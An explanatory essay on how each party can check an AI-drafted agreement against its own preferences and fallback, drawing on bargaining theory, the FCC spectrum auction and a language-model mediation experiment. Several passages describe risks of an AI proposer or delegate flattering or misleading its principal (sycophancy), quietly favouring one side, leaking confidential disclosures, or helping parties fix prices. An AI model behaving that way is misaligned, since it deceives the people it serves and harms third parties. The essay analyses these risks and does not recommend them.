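# How each party can check an AI-proposed deal against its own preferences and fallback

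## What it means to check a proposed deal

A negotiated agreement needs the consent of everyone it binds. People have long paid mediators, brokers and lawyers to draft agreements, and AI systems now do some of this work. They can interview each side separately, search far more combinations of terms than a human mediator could, and propose a complete deal. To check the proposal, each party tries to work out, privately and before signing, whether it would be better off with the deal than without it.

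### The test

The proposer is the AI system that drafts the deal. It may be neutral between the sides or work for one of them. A party is a person or organisation that the deal would bind and that may refuse it. Each party's preferences are how much it values each possible outcome. These are private. A party may tell the proposer much about them, and others can guess at them, but nobody else knows them fully. Each party also has a fallback, which is what it will do and get if it refuses.

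Write u_i(d) for the value of deal d to party i, and f_i for the value of i's fallback, with the risks of that fallback counted. The deal passes i's check when

u_i(d) > f_i

and the amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the margin.

The inequality includes only party i's own values, so Ana can run her test without knowing what Bruno gains, and nobody has to decide whether a dollar matters more to her or to him. Both sides of the inequality are estimates, because a party making the check knows its own preferences but not yet how things will turn out. A deal can therefore pass a sound check and still end badly.

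Economists call a deal individually rational when every party finds it at least as good as its fallback. Requiring every party to strictly prefer the deal suits a real decision better, because signing and performing a contract takes some effort. Individual rationality is easy to confuse with efficiency and fairness, which are more demanding.

Suppose someone is selling a piano and has one other offer for it, at 400 dollars, while the buyer could get an equally good piano elsewhere for 700. Any price between those two passes for both. They settle on 550, and the buyer pays a removal firm 90 to fetch the piano, although the seller owns a van and could have delivered it at a cost of 20. A price of 600 with delivery would have left the seller 30 better off and the buyer 40 better off. The deal at 550 was therefore individually rational but not efficient. A deal is efficient when no joint improvement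 on it remains. A joint improvement (economists say Pareto improvement) is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The inequality also doesn't determine whether a deal is fair. Prices of 410 and 690 both pass, and calling either of them unfair requires a view about how the two people ought to share the 300 dollars between their fallbacks.

People often sign inefficient deals. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the conditions, a language model then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a replacement for their deal, which took effect only if both accepted (a "post-settlement settlement"). Pairs adopted the replacement 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added non-price terms that the participants'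 own agreements almost never contained.

Individual rationality and efficiency can also conflict. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and neither can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile, no trading rules can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy or an expected loss for at least one party. In that situation, if both parties have a right to refuse, some deals that would have been good for both will fall through.

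### Where the idea comes from

The right-hand side of the inequality is what negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Limbury (2023), in *From theory to practice*, recalls that Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) first set out a method (separate the people from the problem, look to interests instead of positions, invent options that benefit both sides, and insist on objective criteria) and only later added that negotiators should work out their BATNA before talking to the other side. Fisher and Ury called the BATNA "the standard against which any proposed agreement should be measured".

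Sebenius (2017) notes in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that game theorists had long used the terms "threat point" and "disagreement point" for the outcome if bargaining fails, before the term BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) existed. According to Sebenius, a deal can be acceptable to both sides only if each prefers it to its BATNA. The deals that meet this condition make up the zone of possible agreement, which is sometimes empty.

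Sebenius also corrects some misreadings that matter for the check. A BATNA is often a negotiated deal with somebody else, although Fisher and Ury's wording suggests that it is whatever one can get without negotiating. Every party has a BATNA, because some course of action always follows a refusal, however unpleasant. One possible course is to keep negotiating with the same counterpart. On Sebenius's account, the least a party should accept is a deal worth the expected value of whatever would follow its "no", which is what f_i represents.

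Fisher and Ury supplied the standard, but a well-known example of the procedure, in which one outsider drafts and the parties judge, predates their book by three years. From 5 to 17 September 1978, President Jimmy Carter hosted Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Within days the two men had stopped speaking to each other. According to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, Carter then acted as go-between, working through proposals with one leader and then the other. His team kept everything in a single negotiating text, which the Americans revised after each round of criticism from the two sides. The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* credits Carter's control of that text with letting him lock in gains and gradually narrow the disagreements. The US State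 Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit mentions multiple annotated drafts of the two "framework" documents that the leaders were working towards.

With a single text, neither Sadat nor Begin had to write a treaty or announce the worst terms he would accept. Each had to find fault with a draft and, at the end, decide whether it was better than going home without an agreement. An AI proposer can run the same procedure, but it can produce almost unlimited drafts and need not keep them short. The Camp David frameworks ran to a few pages, which a leader could read closely with his advisers. A deal that an AI found by searching millions of combinations may be much harder to read, which would make checking it the difficult part of the procedure.

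### Why the check matters for cooperation through AI

Some people who work on the risks of advanced AI hope AI systems will help rivals strike bargains they cannot reach now. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents a fairly concrete version of this hope. Forethought thinks that many mutually beneficial trades go unmade and that conflict wastes a lot of resources. Its examples range from ordinary commerce to war, and include AI developers who race each other because each would lose too much by slowing down alone. The series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes hypothetical software that finds complicated bargains in minutes.

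In the sketch of automated negotiation, a person tells an AI delegate openly what they want. The delegate reads the background documents, asks about the points where it is most uncertain, and builds a model of the person's preferences. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate through a neutral mediating system, which receives confidential information from both and searches for deals that everyone will think well of. If something important comes up and the delegate cannot tell what its principal (the person it works for) would want, it asks. Finally, it returns with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, including how hard it would be to get more.

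Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes uses would need a kind of security that does not yet exist, and that parties will sometimes gain by misrepresenting their position to the mediator. It also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to stop a delegate from serving its principal's short-term gratification instead of their real interests, a failing that AI researchers call sycophancy. Still, Forethought thinks present systems are good enough to experiment with, and that low-stakes negotiations would be a good training ground. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* relies more heavily on a solution to sycophancy. It describes a scenario in which the companies that supply the models have largely solved that problem, and rivals coordinate because each has a trusted, truth-oriented AI advisor.

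The check looks attractive because, if each party can test the finished proposal against its own preferences and fallback, it matters less whether the proposer was wise, neutral or competent. The parties would refuse bad proposals and lose only the time they spent reading them. Yang and Nyarko express this hope when they describe a procedure that needs both parties' acceptance as "ensuring that no party is worse off".

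That guarantee is only as good as the parties' judgement, because a party can check a deal, get it wrong and accept. Yang and Nyarko's participants also had an unusually easy fallback to judge, since refusing meant keeping a deal whose terms they had just agreed, while most parties have to guess what they would get if they refused.

A more general doubt is that the check may only change what Ana has to trust. If she can work out u and f herself, she doesn't have to take the statement "this deal is good for you" on faith, but she still has to get the inputs from somewhere. In Forethought's design, the delegate that brings back the proposal also questioned her about her preferences and will explain the terms to her. If it flatters or misleads her, both sides of her inequality may be wrong, quite possibly in the direction that favours signing. She could ask a second AI to review the proposal,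 but then she would have to trust that one.

The doubt is reasonable, but it proves less than it may seem to. Outsiders can hardly test the claim "This deal is good for you", because it mixes facts about the world with facts about Ana. "A regulator will approve this product with probability 70%" is a narrower claim, and people other than the proposer can have informed opinions about it. Moving trust from the first kind of claim to the second is useful if the second is easier to test, which will vary from deal to deal.

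Even with a flawless check, a party would still have to trust the proposer in some ways. The check comes after the party has disclosed its confidential information, so it cannot protect against a proposer that leaks. It also cannot stop a proposer from favouring one side within the zone of possible agreement. If Ana's fallback is worth 80, a biased proposer could keep offering her deals worth 81, and every one would pass. Nor does the check protect people outside the deal. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could be used for price-fixing or plotting a coup, and such deals may pass every participant's check.

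### Ana and Bruno

One small case will carry the rest of the discussion. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

Ana is a designer. Bruno is a manufacturer who wants a licence to make a product from one of her designs. Ana also has an outside buyer, who has offered her 100 for the design. She puts the chance that this sale closes at 80%, and if it does not close she gets nothing. Her fallback is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. (It is itself a negotiated deal with somebody else, as Sebenius says fallbacks often are.)

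The AI system proposes that Bruno pay Ana 60 now and 60 more if a regulator approves the product. It forecasts approval at 70%. On that forecast the deal is worth 60 + 0.7 × 60 = 102 to Ana, which gives her a margin of 22.

| Ana's choice | What happens | Chance | Who supplied the chance | Ana receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Regulator approves | 70% | Proposer | 120 |
| Accept | Regulator does not approve | 30% | Proposer | 60 |
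| Refuse | Outside sale closes | 80% | Ana | 100 |
| Refuse | Outside sale falls through | 20% | Ana | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all the other terms of the licence net to zero for Ana, so the payments are the deal's whole value to her. We also assume that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payoff, however widely the results may spread. Bruno has to run his own check, using a fallback and preferences that Ana cannot see.

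The deal passes comfortably on these figures. Ana can check the multiplication in her head, but not the 70%, which comes from the system that drafted the deal. If approval fails, she will have 60, which is 20 less than her fallback was worth when she gave it up.

### The steps in order

1. **Set up the exchange.** Ana makes sure that she has the complete terms, that nothing binds her until she accepts, and that a refusal really does leave her free to go to the outside buyer.
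2. **Estimate the fallback.** She works out what refusal would bring, including the chance that the outside sale collapses, and preferably does so before she studies the proposal.
3. **Score the terms.** She puts a value on each thing the deal gives her and takes from her, according to her own preferences and not the proposer's summary of them.
4. **Find the conditions.** She looks for every contingency, that is, every uncertain event that changes what the deal pays or requires. The regulator's approval is the obvious one, and there may be others in the text.
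5. **Test the forecasts.** She asks where the 70% came from and how far it could fall before she would do better to refuse.
6. **Deal with terms too complex to value.** She simplifies them, puts limits on them or asks for their removal.
7. **Strip out the presentation.** She checks whether her answer would change if the same terms reached her in a different order, in different words or beside a different comparison.
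8. **Decide.** She compares the two values, considers how wrong each of them might be, and accepts, refuses or asks for changes.

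## When checking a deal takes less work than designing one

Ana's eight steps could take ten minutes or ten weeks. A check is easy if a party needs little time, skill and information to decide with a chance of error it can tolerate. A tenant can read a one-page lease in five minutes, but if she doesn't know what similar flats rent for, she still won't know whether to sign.

A party can tolerate more error in its estimates when a deal beats its fallback by a wider margin. The proposed licence is worth 102 to Ana and her fallback is worth 80, so she will still choose correctly as long as the errors in her two estimates add up to less than 22. If the licence were worth 82, the errors would have to add up to less than 2. A deal with a wide margin therefore takes less work to check than one with a narrow margin, although Ana needs at least a rough estimate to know which kind she has.

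### Ten issues with five options each

Suppose the licence leaves ten issues open (territory, duration, quality control and so on) and each has five possible settings. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 packages. Looking at one package every second, without a break, would take 113 days. Ana only has to judge the package that the proposer sends her. If her values add up across issues, she can score each of the ten settings, add the scores and compare the total with her fallback.

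The proposer can handle each issue separately if each party's value for a deal is the sum of its values for the individual settings. For each issue, it picks the setting with the highest combined value, then uses money to share the gain. This takes 50 numbers from each party rather than ten million. The proposer's work grows when issues interact. For example, an exclusive territory may be worth far more to Bruno under a ten-year licence than under a one-year licence, so the proposer has to consider territory and duration together. Ana's work grows much less, because she only has to consider how the ten settings in the proposed deal affect one another.

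Ana may take little comfort in doing less work than the proposer. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray describes research by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that AI makes work easy to produce without making it easy to judge, so human checking becomes the bottleneck. A proposer could send Ana a hundred packages in an afternoon with almost no effort, and the hundredth might take her as long to read as the first.

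### Proving that a deal is the best one

Showing that a deal beats the fallback takes far less information than showing that no better deal exists. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, measured how much information the second task requires. In their model, people divide L items, and each person's value for one item may depend on which others they get. Money can change hands, so the efficient division is the one with the highest total value. A full description of one person's preferences needs a number for every possible bundle, or 2ᴸ − 1 numbers. With 30 items, that is more than a billion.

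To see whether a procedure could skip most of the list, Nisan and Segal consider a very favourable case, in which an oracle already knows everybody's values and the best division and only has to convince an outsider. The oracle announces a message, and each person accepts or rejects it by checking it against their own values. Unanimous acceptance has to prove that the division is the best.

Suppose there are two people, and an alternative to the proposed division would be worth 7 more to the first and 9 less to the second. The alternative is worse overall, but neither person can confirm this because neither knows the other's number. The oracle can solve this by naming a price of 8. The first person confirms that she would gain less than 8, and the second confirms that he would lose more than 8, which rules the alternative out. The oracle's message has to rule out every alternative in this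 way, and with two people there are 2ᴸ − 1 of them.

Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure that finds or verifies the best division must reveal a full set of prices showing that no switch would improve it, even if everyone tells the truth. In the hardest cases, all divisions are equally good, so the gain from any switch equals the loss, and the price must match that amount exactly. The prices then carry as much information as one person's entire list of values.

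With two people, selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder secures at least half of the greatest possible value. But guaranteeing any larger share, even one short of the maximum, takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. The parties need far less communication only when their values have a known structure. For example, if the items are substitutes in the economists' technical sense, one price per item is enough.

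Ana's check takes less work because she only compares the deal with her own fallback, and she doesn't need to know anyone else's values. Each party makes one comparison and answers yes or no, however many items the deal covers. But two yeses show only that the deal beats both fallbacks, and one of the other 9,765,624 packages might still be better for everyone.

The obstacle that Nisan and Segal found is how much information the parties would have to provide, so a faster computer doesn't remove it. A proposer has to guess at preferences or assume that they have a convenient form. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) models an AI mediator that searches for compromise texts, such as a draft constitution for an online community. In the basic version, each member approves a text if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is, so checking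 takes one comparison. But the model also assumes that the mediator knows every member's ideal, which somebody would have to supply in practice.

### The FCC's incentive auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran a large public sale that combined very hard computation with very easy checks. It paid some television stations to give up their frequencies, moved the rest into fewer channels and sold the freed spectrum to mobile carriers for wireless internet.

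The hard part of the auction was fitting the stations into the available channels. In *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), who advised the FCC on the auction, count 2,993 US and Canadian stations and about 2.7 million constraints of the form "station A cannot use this channel if station B uses that one". With 29 channels to choose from, the number of conceivable channel plans has more than 4,300 digits. A computer can quickly check a given plan against the constraints, but no known method quickly finds a workable plan in every case.

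The paper also states that, if a widely believed hypothesis is true, the worst-case computing time must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. That is no longer a safe assumption. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that its models have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve such problems. Better algorithms would have helped the FCC's computers, but they would not have changed what a broadcaster had to work out.

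The FCC offered each station a high opening price for going off the air, then a series of lower ones. At each cut, the owner could accept the new price or leave the auction for good and keep broadcasting. Before cutting a station's price, the FCC's software looked for a channel plan that would fit that station alongside all those that had already left. If it found one within the time limit, the cut went ahead. Otherwise, the price stopped falling and the station was set to sell at the last price its owner had accepted. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, put the number of these searches at about 75,000.

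An owner whose station is worth $40 million to her should accept every price above that and leave when the price drops below it. If she leaves earlier, she may miss a profitable sale, and if she stays longer, she may have to sell at a loss. Milgrom and Segal point out that this is her best course even if she doesn't understand how the FCC sets prices or doesn't trust it to follow its own rules. She only needs to know that her price will never rise and that she can leave whenever it is cut. She doesn't need an exact figure for her station either. When the offer is $60 million, she only needs to know that the station is worth less than that to her.

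The FCC could instead have used a Vickrey auction, which pays each seller according to how much its participation changes the best achievable total. In theory, honest bidding is the best strategy in that auction too. But each payment depends on the difference between the results of two very large optimisations, and Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of them would change a single station's payment by 20 times the average station's value. Owners could not have redone the calculation, partly because the law kept other bids confidential. In the falling-price auction the FCC used, a computing error could change what the FCC paid or which stations it bought, but it could not make an owner regret answering honestly.

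In the end, 175 stations went off the air. Broadcasters received about 10 billion dollars, and the wireless licences sold for 19.8 billion. The sellers also revealed little about their minimum prices, since an owner who accepts 60 million dollars never has to disclose whether she would have taken 10 million.

The auction could miss the best overall result even when every owner answered correctly. Leyton-Brown and colleagues use an example with three stations in a row, where the central one interferes with both neighbours, which don't interfere with each other. Suppose only one channel remains, the northern station is worth 30 million, the central 40 million and the southern 20 million, and all three see the same falling price. The central station leaves the auction first, at 40 million, and takes the channel. The other two no longer fit, so they sell for 40 million each. This takes stations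 worth 50 million in total off the air, when the FCC could have bought out the central one and lost only 40 million of value. The real auction adjusted prices for size and interference to reduce this problem. In simulations on a region small enough to solve exactly, the design lost at most 10% more value than the minimum possible.

The quality of the hidden computation considerably affected the total. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues simulated the auction again with the best ready-made solver instead of the FCC's custom one. They found that both the average cost and the lost value could have risen by more than 20%. An owner could not have noticed this by comparing her price with her station's value.

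### What keeps the check cheap

The broadcasters' check was easy largely because Congress and the FCC had set it up to be easy. Most of that ease came from five features, and ordinary deals often lack at least one of them.

An owner could observe the terms, because she saw a price and knew what she would give up for it. Ana's licence might oblige Bruno to make "reasonable efforts" to market the product, but she will never visit the factory or sales office where he would make them. She would then be valuing her guess about the terms, and a proposer that knew more than she did could take advantage of that.

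Owners also knew, more or less, what their stations were worth to them. Other deals are harder to judge by reading the terms. For example, a person with a job offer in a city where she has never lived can understand every clause of the contract and still not know whether she would be happy there. She might learn more from a trial month than from further reading.

Each eligible station had a stable fallback. The 2012 law that authorised the auction promised it interference-free coverage on some channel, though not necessarily its old one. In a public notice, the FCC added that it would treat stations the same in the repacking whether or not they took part in the auction. Without such promises, an owner might have accepted a poor price for fear of what would happen after a refusal. Ana's fallback is less secure, because her outside buyer may withdraw while she is still reading the proposal.

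Few uncertain events affected what a selling owner would receive. Ana's deal has one contingency, the regulator's approval, so it has two outcomes. Ten separate yes-or-no events would give 1,024 combinations, each with its own payment and probability. With enough events, a party cannot value the terms at all.

Finally, owners could see the opening prices before deciding whether to take part, and they could drop out in any later round. The FCC (2015) planned opening offers of up to 900 million dollars and promised to announce them at least 60 days ahead. A party that has to commit before seeing the proposal cannot check the deal. It has to judge the system proposing it, based on what sort of deals that system tends to produce and how bad the worst of them might be.

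Even in the auction, the simple comparison was not enough for some owners. A company with several stations could sometimes gain by withholding one, because that might raise the price of the others. Some owners also had a third option, which was to take a smaller payment and move to a lower-quality band (VHF). Only 52% of bids to move to the lower part of that band succeeded, and only 13% of bids to move to the upper part. Leyton-Brown and colleagues know of no optimal strategy for an owner in that position. Ana would face a similar difficulty if refusing this licence affected a second contract she was negotiating with Bruno.

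### Who gets the gain

A party can check a deal perfectly and still gain almost nothing from it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, explain how with a model in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

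Suppose the budget is 0 if the proposal fails. The deciding voter wants 50 and dislikes a budget that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount, so 0 and 100 are equally bad for her. The superintendent wants 100. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so the superintendent proposes 100 instead of the voter's preferred 50, and it passes. Requiring the voter to strictly prefer the proposal helps her little, because 99 would then pass.

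In general, the worse the voter's fallback, the more the official can extract. If rejection meant a budget of 20, the superintendent could get at most 80, and with a fallback of 40, at most 60. Romer and Rosenthal draw a conclusion they call "seemingly perverse," that most voters may do better if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal would then no longer mean going without schools.

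Oregon offered a possible test because state law tied each school district's fallback budget to its 1916 spending. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts that spent little in 1916 would later approve larger budgets. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing that test when they published.

An AI proposer that works for Bruno would be in the superintendent's position. The more accurate its estimate of Ana's fallback, the closer to 80 its offer could be, and Ana could not learn from her check that it could easily have offered 95.

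The model has one vote, complete information and no competing proposals. Competition would help the voter, because a rival official could offer 60 and win. Uncertainty may well hurt her. Lupia (1992) finds conditions under which a single agenda setter and any degree of voter uncertainty leave voters choosing between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy. Intuitively, if voters cannot tell a proposal of 70 from one of 100, the setter has little reason to moderate the proposal.

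Further rounds of proposals don't necessarily help either. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a setter who can put one proposal after another to a legislature. In a wide range of settings, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point. This result carries over poorly to a contract, because the setter in a legislature needs only a majority and can leave some members worse off. Ana has a veto, so she can keep her fallback by refusing every proposal, although she may never be offered much more than that.

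### People outside the deal

People who are affected by a deal but not bound by it have no check on it. For example, two bakeries might each sell 1,000 loaves a week at 4 dollars. Each loaf costs 3 dollars to make, so each bakery earns 1,000 dollars a week. They agree to charge 5 dollars, sales fall to 800 loaves each, and each now earns 1,600 dollars. The agreement passes both bakers' checks. Their customers pay an extra dollar on 1,600 loaves and go without another 400 they would have bought at the old price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the customers lose about 1,800 dollars a week, while the bakers gain 1,200 between them.

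The bakers' agreement is ordinary price-fixing, and checking it more carefully would only make them surer that they wanted it. Leyton-Brown and colleagues state that a trade that benefits both sides must raise total value if it harms no third parties, but may lower total value if it does. The bakers' agreement harms third parties.

The FCC faced the same problem. Viewers could not bid in the auction, and every station that stayed on the air had to accept whatever channel the repacking assigned to it. The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade group, warned in *Voluntary Spectrum Incentive Auction Should Not Harm Broadcasters* that some of the rules could hurt the remaining stations and their viewers. Their main protection was a limit the FCC built into the constraints before the bidding began, which barred any single station from interfering with the signal reaching more than 0.5%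 of another station's existing audience.

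## Setting up the proposal and each party's right to refuse

Congress and the FCC set the rules of the spectrum auction before any owner had to make a decision. Ana and Bruno have to agree on their own rules before the proposer starts work, covering how it will question them, what information it may pass on, and what happens if one of them says no.

### The basic procedure

The proposer usually interviews each party alone first. It then drafts a complete agreement, and each party answers yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If both say yes, the draft becomes the deal. Otherwise, each party keeps its fallback.

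Human mediators have long collected private answers like this. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) quotes John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, who explained that late in a hard negotiation, each side wants the other to move first because one concession may look like a willingness to concede everything. A yes that only the mediator hears avoids this risk. Dunlop wrote that mediators often got a yes from each side separately, and only then told both that they had agreed.

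The answers are not fully private, because if Ana says yes and no deal follows, she knows that Bruno said no. Fanning shows that this inference can ruin the procedure. In his model, two people divide a dollar, and each may be an inflexible type who will never accept less than a fixed share. Flexible people pretend to be inflexible and give way slowly. Suppose a mediator offers a compromise and announces it only if both accept. A flexible person who accepts and then hears nothing concludes that her opponent is probably inflexible and becomes more willing to give in. A flexible opponent who foresees this would rather reject the compromise and wait.

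Fanning's remedy is for the mediator to occasionally not announce a deal that both sides have accepted. Silence then no longer proves that the other side refused, and when both people are likely to be flexible, they can do better than they would without a mediator. A company probably wouldn't want to advertise this feature, but the problem it addresses arises only if the parties keep bargaining after a failed proposal. If Ana goes straight to her outside buyer, it doesn't matter what Bruno could infer from her yes.

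Ana should also establish that her yes applies only to the exact text she read, that silence counts as a refusal, and that her acceptance expires on a fixed date. If she says yes on Monday and Bruno has until Friday to answer, he can spend the week looking for something better while her outside buyer loses patience.

### One proposal or several

If the proposer makes a single, final proposal, refusing it cannot bring Ana a better draft, so she should accept anything worth more than 80 to her. But the proposer then has only one chance to understand what she wants.

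With several rounds, the proposer can learn from refusals. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) presents software that makes proposals while two people bargain directly. Each person first ranks the issues, then ranks the options within each issue. In a trial with 48 people, this was easier and much quicker than putting numbers on everything. From the rankings, the software estimates how each person would order all the possible agreements, and it suggests ones that rank reasonably high for both. Either person can reject a suggestion or leave, and leaving preserves the status quo. In a second experiment, with 82 people, every mediated negotiation ended in agreement, while some of the unmediated ones ran out of time or ended in a walkout. The mediated negotiations were also faster, and participants were more satisfied with the result.

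Other methods improve a draft in small steps. Aalto University's *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* outlines one called Joint Gains, in which the participants start from a current alternative and answer questions that show which way each would like to move it. The system calculates a direction that benefits everyone, and the participants compare pairs of options to decide how far to move that way. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes an algorithm that uses only each party's preferred direction. The paper proves that, if preferences are suitably smooth and convex, the process ends at a point where no small change would help everybody. Each step is easy to check because a party only has to compare the new draft with the last one. But the parties have to answer many questions, and one of them may block a good step in the hope of a better one.

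A language model can also help without proposing a deal. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) use one to prepare people before they negotiate directly. The negotiators have no draft to refuse, so they have to find a deal themselves.

### Refusing before or after seeing the terms

Ana and Bruno could promise in advance to accept whatever the system decides, which would make it an arbitrator. Companies seem to dislike making such promises. Fanning cites a survey of the top lawyers at Fortune 1000 companies, in which over 42% said they always or often used mediation in each of three kinds of dispute. Fewer than 17% said the same of binding arbitration.

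However, keeping the right to refuse limits how much a mediator can help. Fanning compares the best possible mediator with a designer who can impose agreements and can also forbid them when both parties claim to be inflexible. The designer always does better, and in some cases achieves full efficiency where a mediator cannot improve on unmediated bargaining at all. Fanning concludes that the parties' freedom to ignore a mediator limits what a mediator can achieve far more than the mediator's lack of information does.

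The comparison assumes a designer who reliably pursues the parties' joint interests. Ana can't be sure that an AI system Bruno may have chosen will do the same, so she has good reason to keep her veto and accept some lost deals. Voluntary procedures can still settle many disputes. In a randomised study of contested custody cases, which Fanning also cites, 89% of the cases in the mediation group settled out of court, compared with 28% in the control group.

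### Settling again after signing

The parties can also bring in the proposer after they have signed a deal of their own. Raiffa (1985) introduced and named this idea in *Post-settlement settlements*. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a version in which the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they could improve it. In another version, an outsider drafts a replacement, and the signed deal stands unless both parties accept the replacement.

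If the parties sign a deal before considering AI proposals to replace it, that deal becomes each party's fallback. Suppose Ana has already signed the licence and values it at 102. A replacement has to beat 102, and her outside buyer no longer matters. She will accept fewer proposals than when her fallback was 80, but if she refuses one, she keeps terms she has read and accepted. In AutoMed, by contrast, refusing every proposal leaves the parties with the status quo, which may be an ongoing strike.

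Signing first may also make it safer to tell the truth. Yang and Nyarko argue that private information is valuable before a deal mainly because the other side could use it to change the price. Suppose Bruno needs the finished design early for a trade fair. If Ana learns this before the price is fixed, she can hold out for a higher price. After signing, she cannot reopen the price without his consent, so he can safely mention the fair. If early delivery costs her 2 and is worth 15 to him, a replacement deal could add early delivery and pay her 5 more. The licence would then be worth 105 to her, and Bruno would gain 10.

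The best evidence Yang and Nyarko cite for this is a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020). Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most, which was also the cheapest for them to serve. Revealing it before the auction could start a price war, but a supplier who waited until after winning could keep the savings. Only 42% of bidders recommended the location before the auction, while 94% of winners recommended it afterwards.

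Yang and Nyarko also give the case against their argument. A post-settlement round is itself a negotiation, with a higher fallback for each side, and some studies have found that a better fallback doesn't increase disclosure and may reduce it. In the trade fair example, Ana and Bruno still have to divide the gain of 13 from early delivery. If Bruno tells the proposer that early delivery is worth only 4 to him, the proposer may offer Ana 3 for it instead of 5. So he still has a reason to understate what he would pay for anything new, even though the signed deal protects what he has already won. Signing also doesn't protect him if he and Ana expect to negotiate another licence next year and she may learn what he says now.

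### The web-domain experiment

Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure in January 2026 with 344 American participants recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. They bargained by text chat and could make binding offers. Each person earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them.

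Pairs in the control group kept the deal they had made. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. The model had the signed agreement and the chat transcript, but not the confidential role instructions unless participants chose to paste them in. It then wrote a proposal, which each person saw beside the original deal and accepted or rejected alone.

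Of the 75 treatment pairs, 65 adopted the proposal. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair nobody did. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and fell in the other two. Every proposal added non-price terms, such as a closing date or a rule about who pays the transfer fee, while only 12 of the pairs had included any in their own deals. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 in the treatment group and 4.90 in the control group. Treatment participants also rated the agreement fairer and were happier with the process, but the two groups found their agreements about equally clear.

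Yang and Nyarko infer from the acceptances that the model routinely found improvements for both parties. That inference would be sound if every participant had checked the proposal correctly, but nobody scored the agreements against the interests in the role instructions. A teacher who accepted a duty to help with the transfer may have gained from a smoother sale or may have taken on unpaid work without much thought.

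The acceptance pattern doesn't settle whether people's answers depended on the terms. Of the 150 individuals, 139 (about 93%) said yes. If everyone said yes with that probability regardless of the terms, both members of a pair would accept about 86% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. The experiment could have tested this by slipping in some proposals that made one side worse off than the signed deal and counting how many people refused them, but it included none.

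The participants didn't go along with everything, though. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, and only 29 of the 105 people whose view was clear enough to classify wanted it. People who turn down an idea in an interview probably don't accept every clause they are shown. The participants also had the original deal to compare against.

The gap in satisfaction is weaker evidence because control participants had no interview. Some of the difference may come from three minutes of attention or from enjoying something described as a "win-win". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest giving future control groups a comparable interaction. One could interview both groups, then show the control group its own agreement, tidied up but otherwise unchanged.

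Treatment participants also knew before they started bargaining that an AI system would later look for improvements. They might have left terms out because they expected the AI to add them, which would make its contribution look larger. There is no sign of this in the data, since 16% of treatment deals contained non-price terms before the AI proposed changes, compared with about 10% of control deals. The proposals probably helped most pairs, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

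### Why earlier systems changed few deals

Computers proposed post-settlement improvements long before language models existed, but with much less success. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, built Negotiation Assistant. Users put numbers on their preferences, and the system scored each offer against those numbers during the bargaining, then suggested improvements once a pair had agreed. Inspire, a web-based system widely used in research, took a similar approach. Gettinger, Filzmoser and Köszegi (2016) studied its post-settlement phase in *Why can't we settle again?*

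Yang and Nyarko report the counts from both systems, which the table sets beside their own:

| Study | Pairs who could use the post-settlement step | Pairs who entered it | Pairs who changed their deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell | 14, all with inefficient deals | 6 | 3, all scored improvements |
| Gettinger and colleagues | 163, all with inefficient deals | 52 | 21, all scored improvements |
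| Yang and Nyarko | 75, efficiency unknown | 75 | 65, by mutual acceptance |

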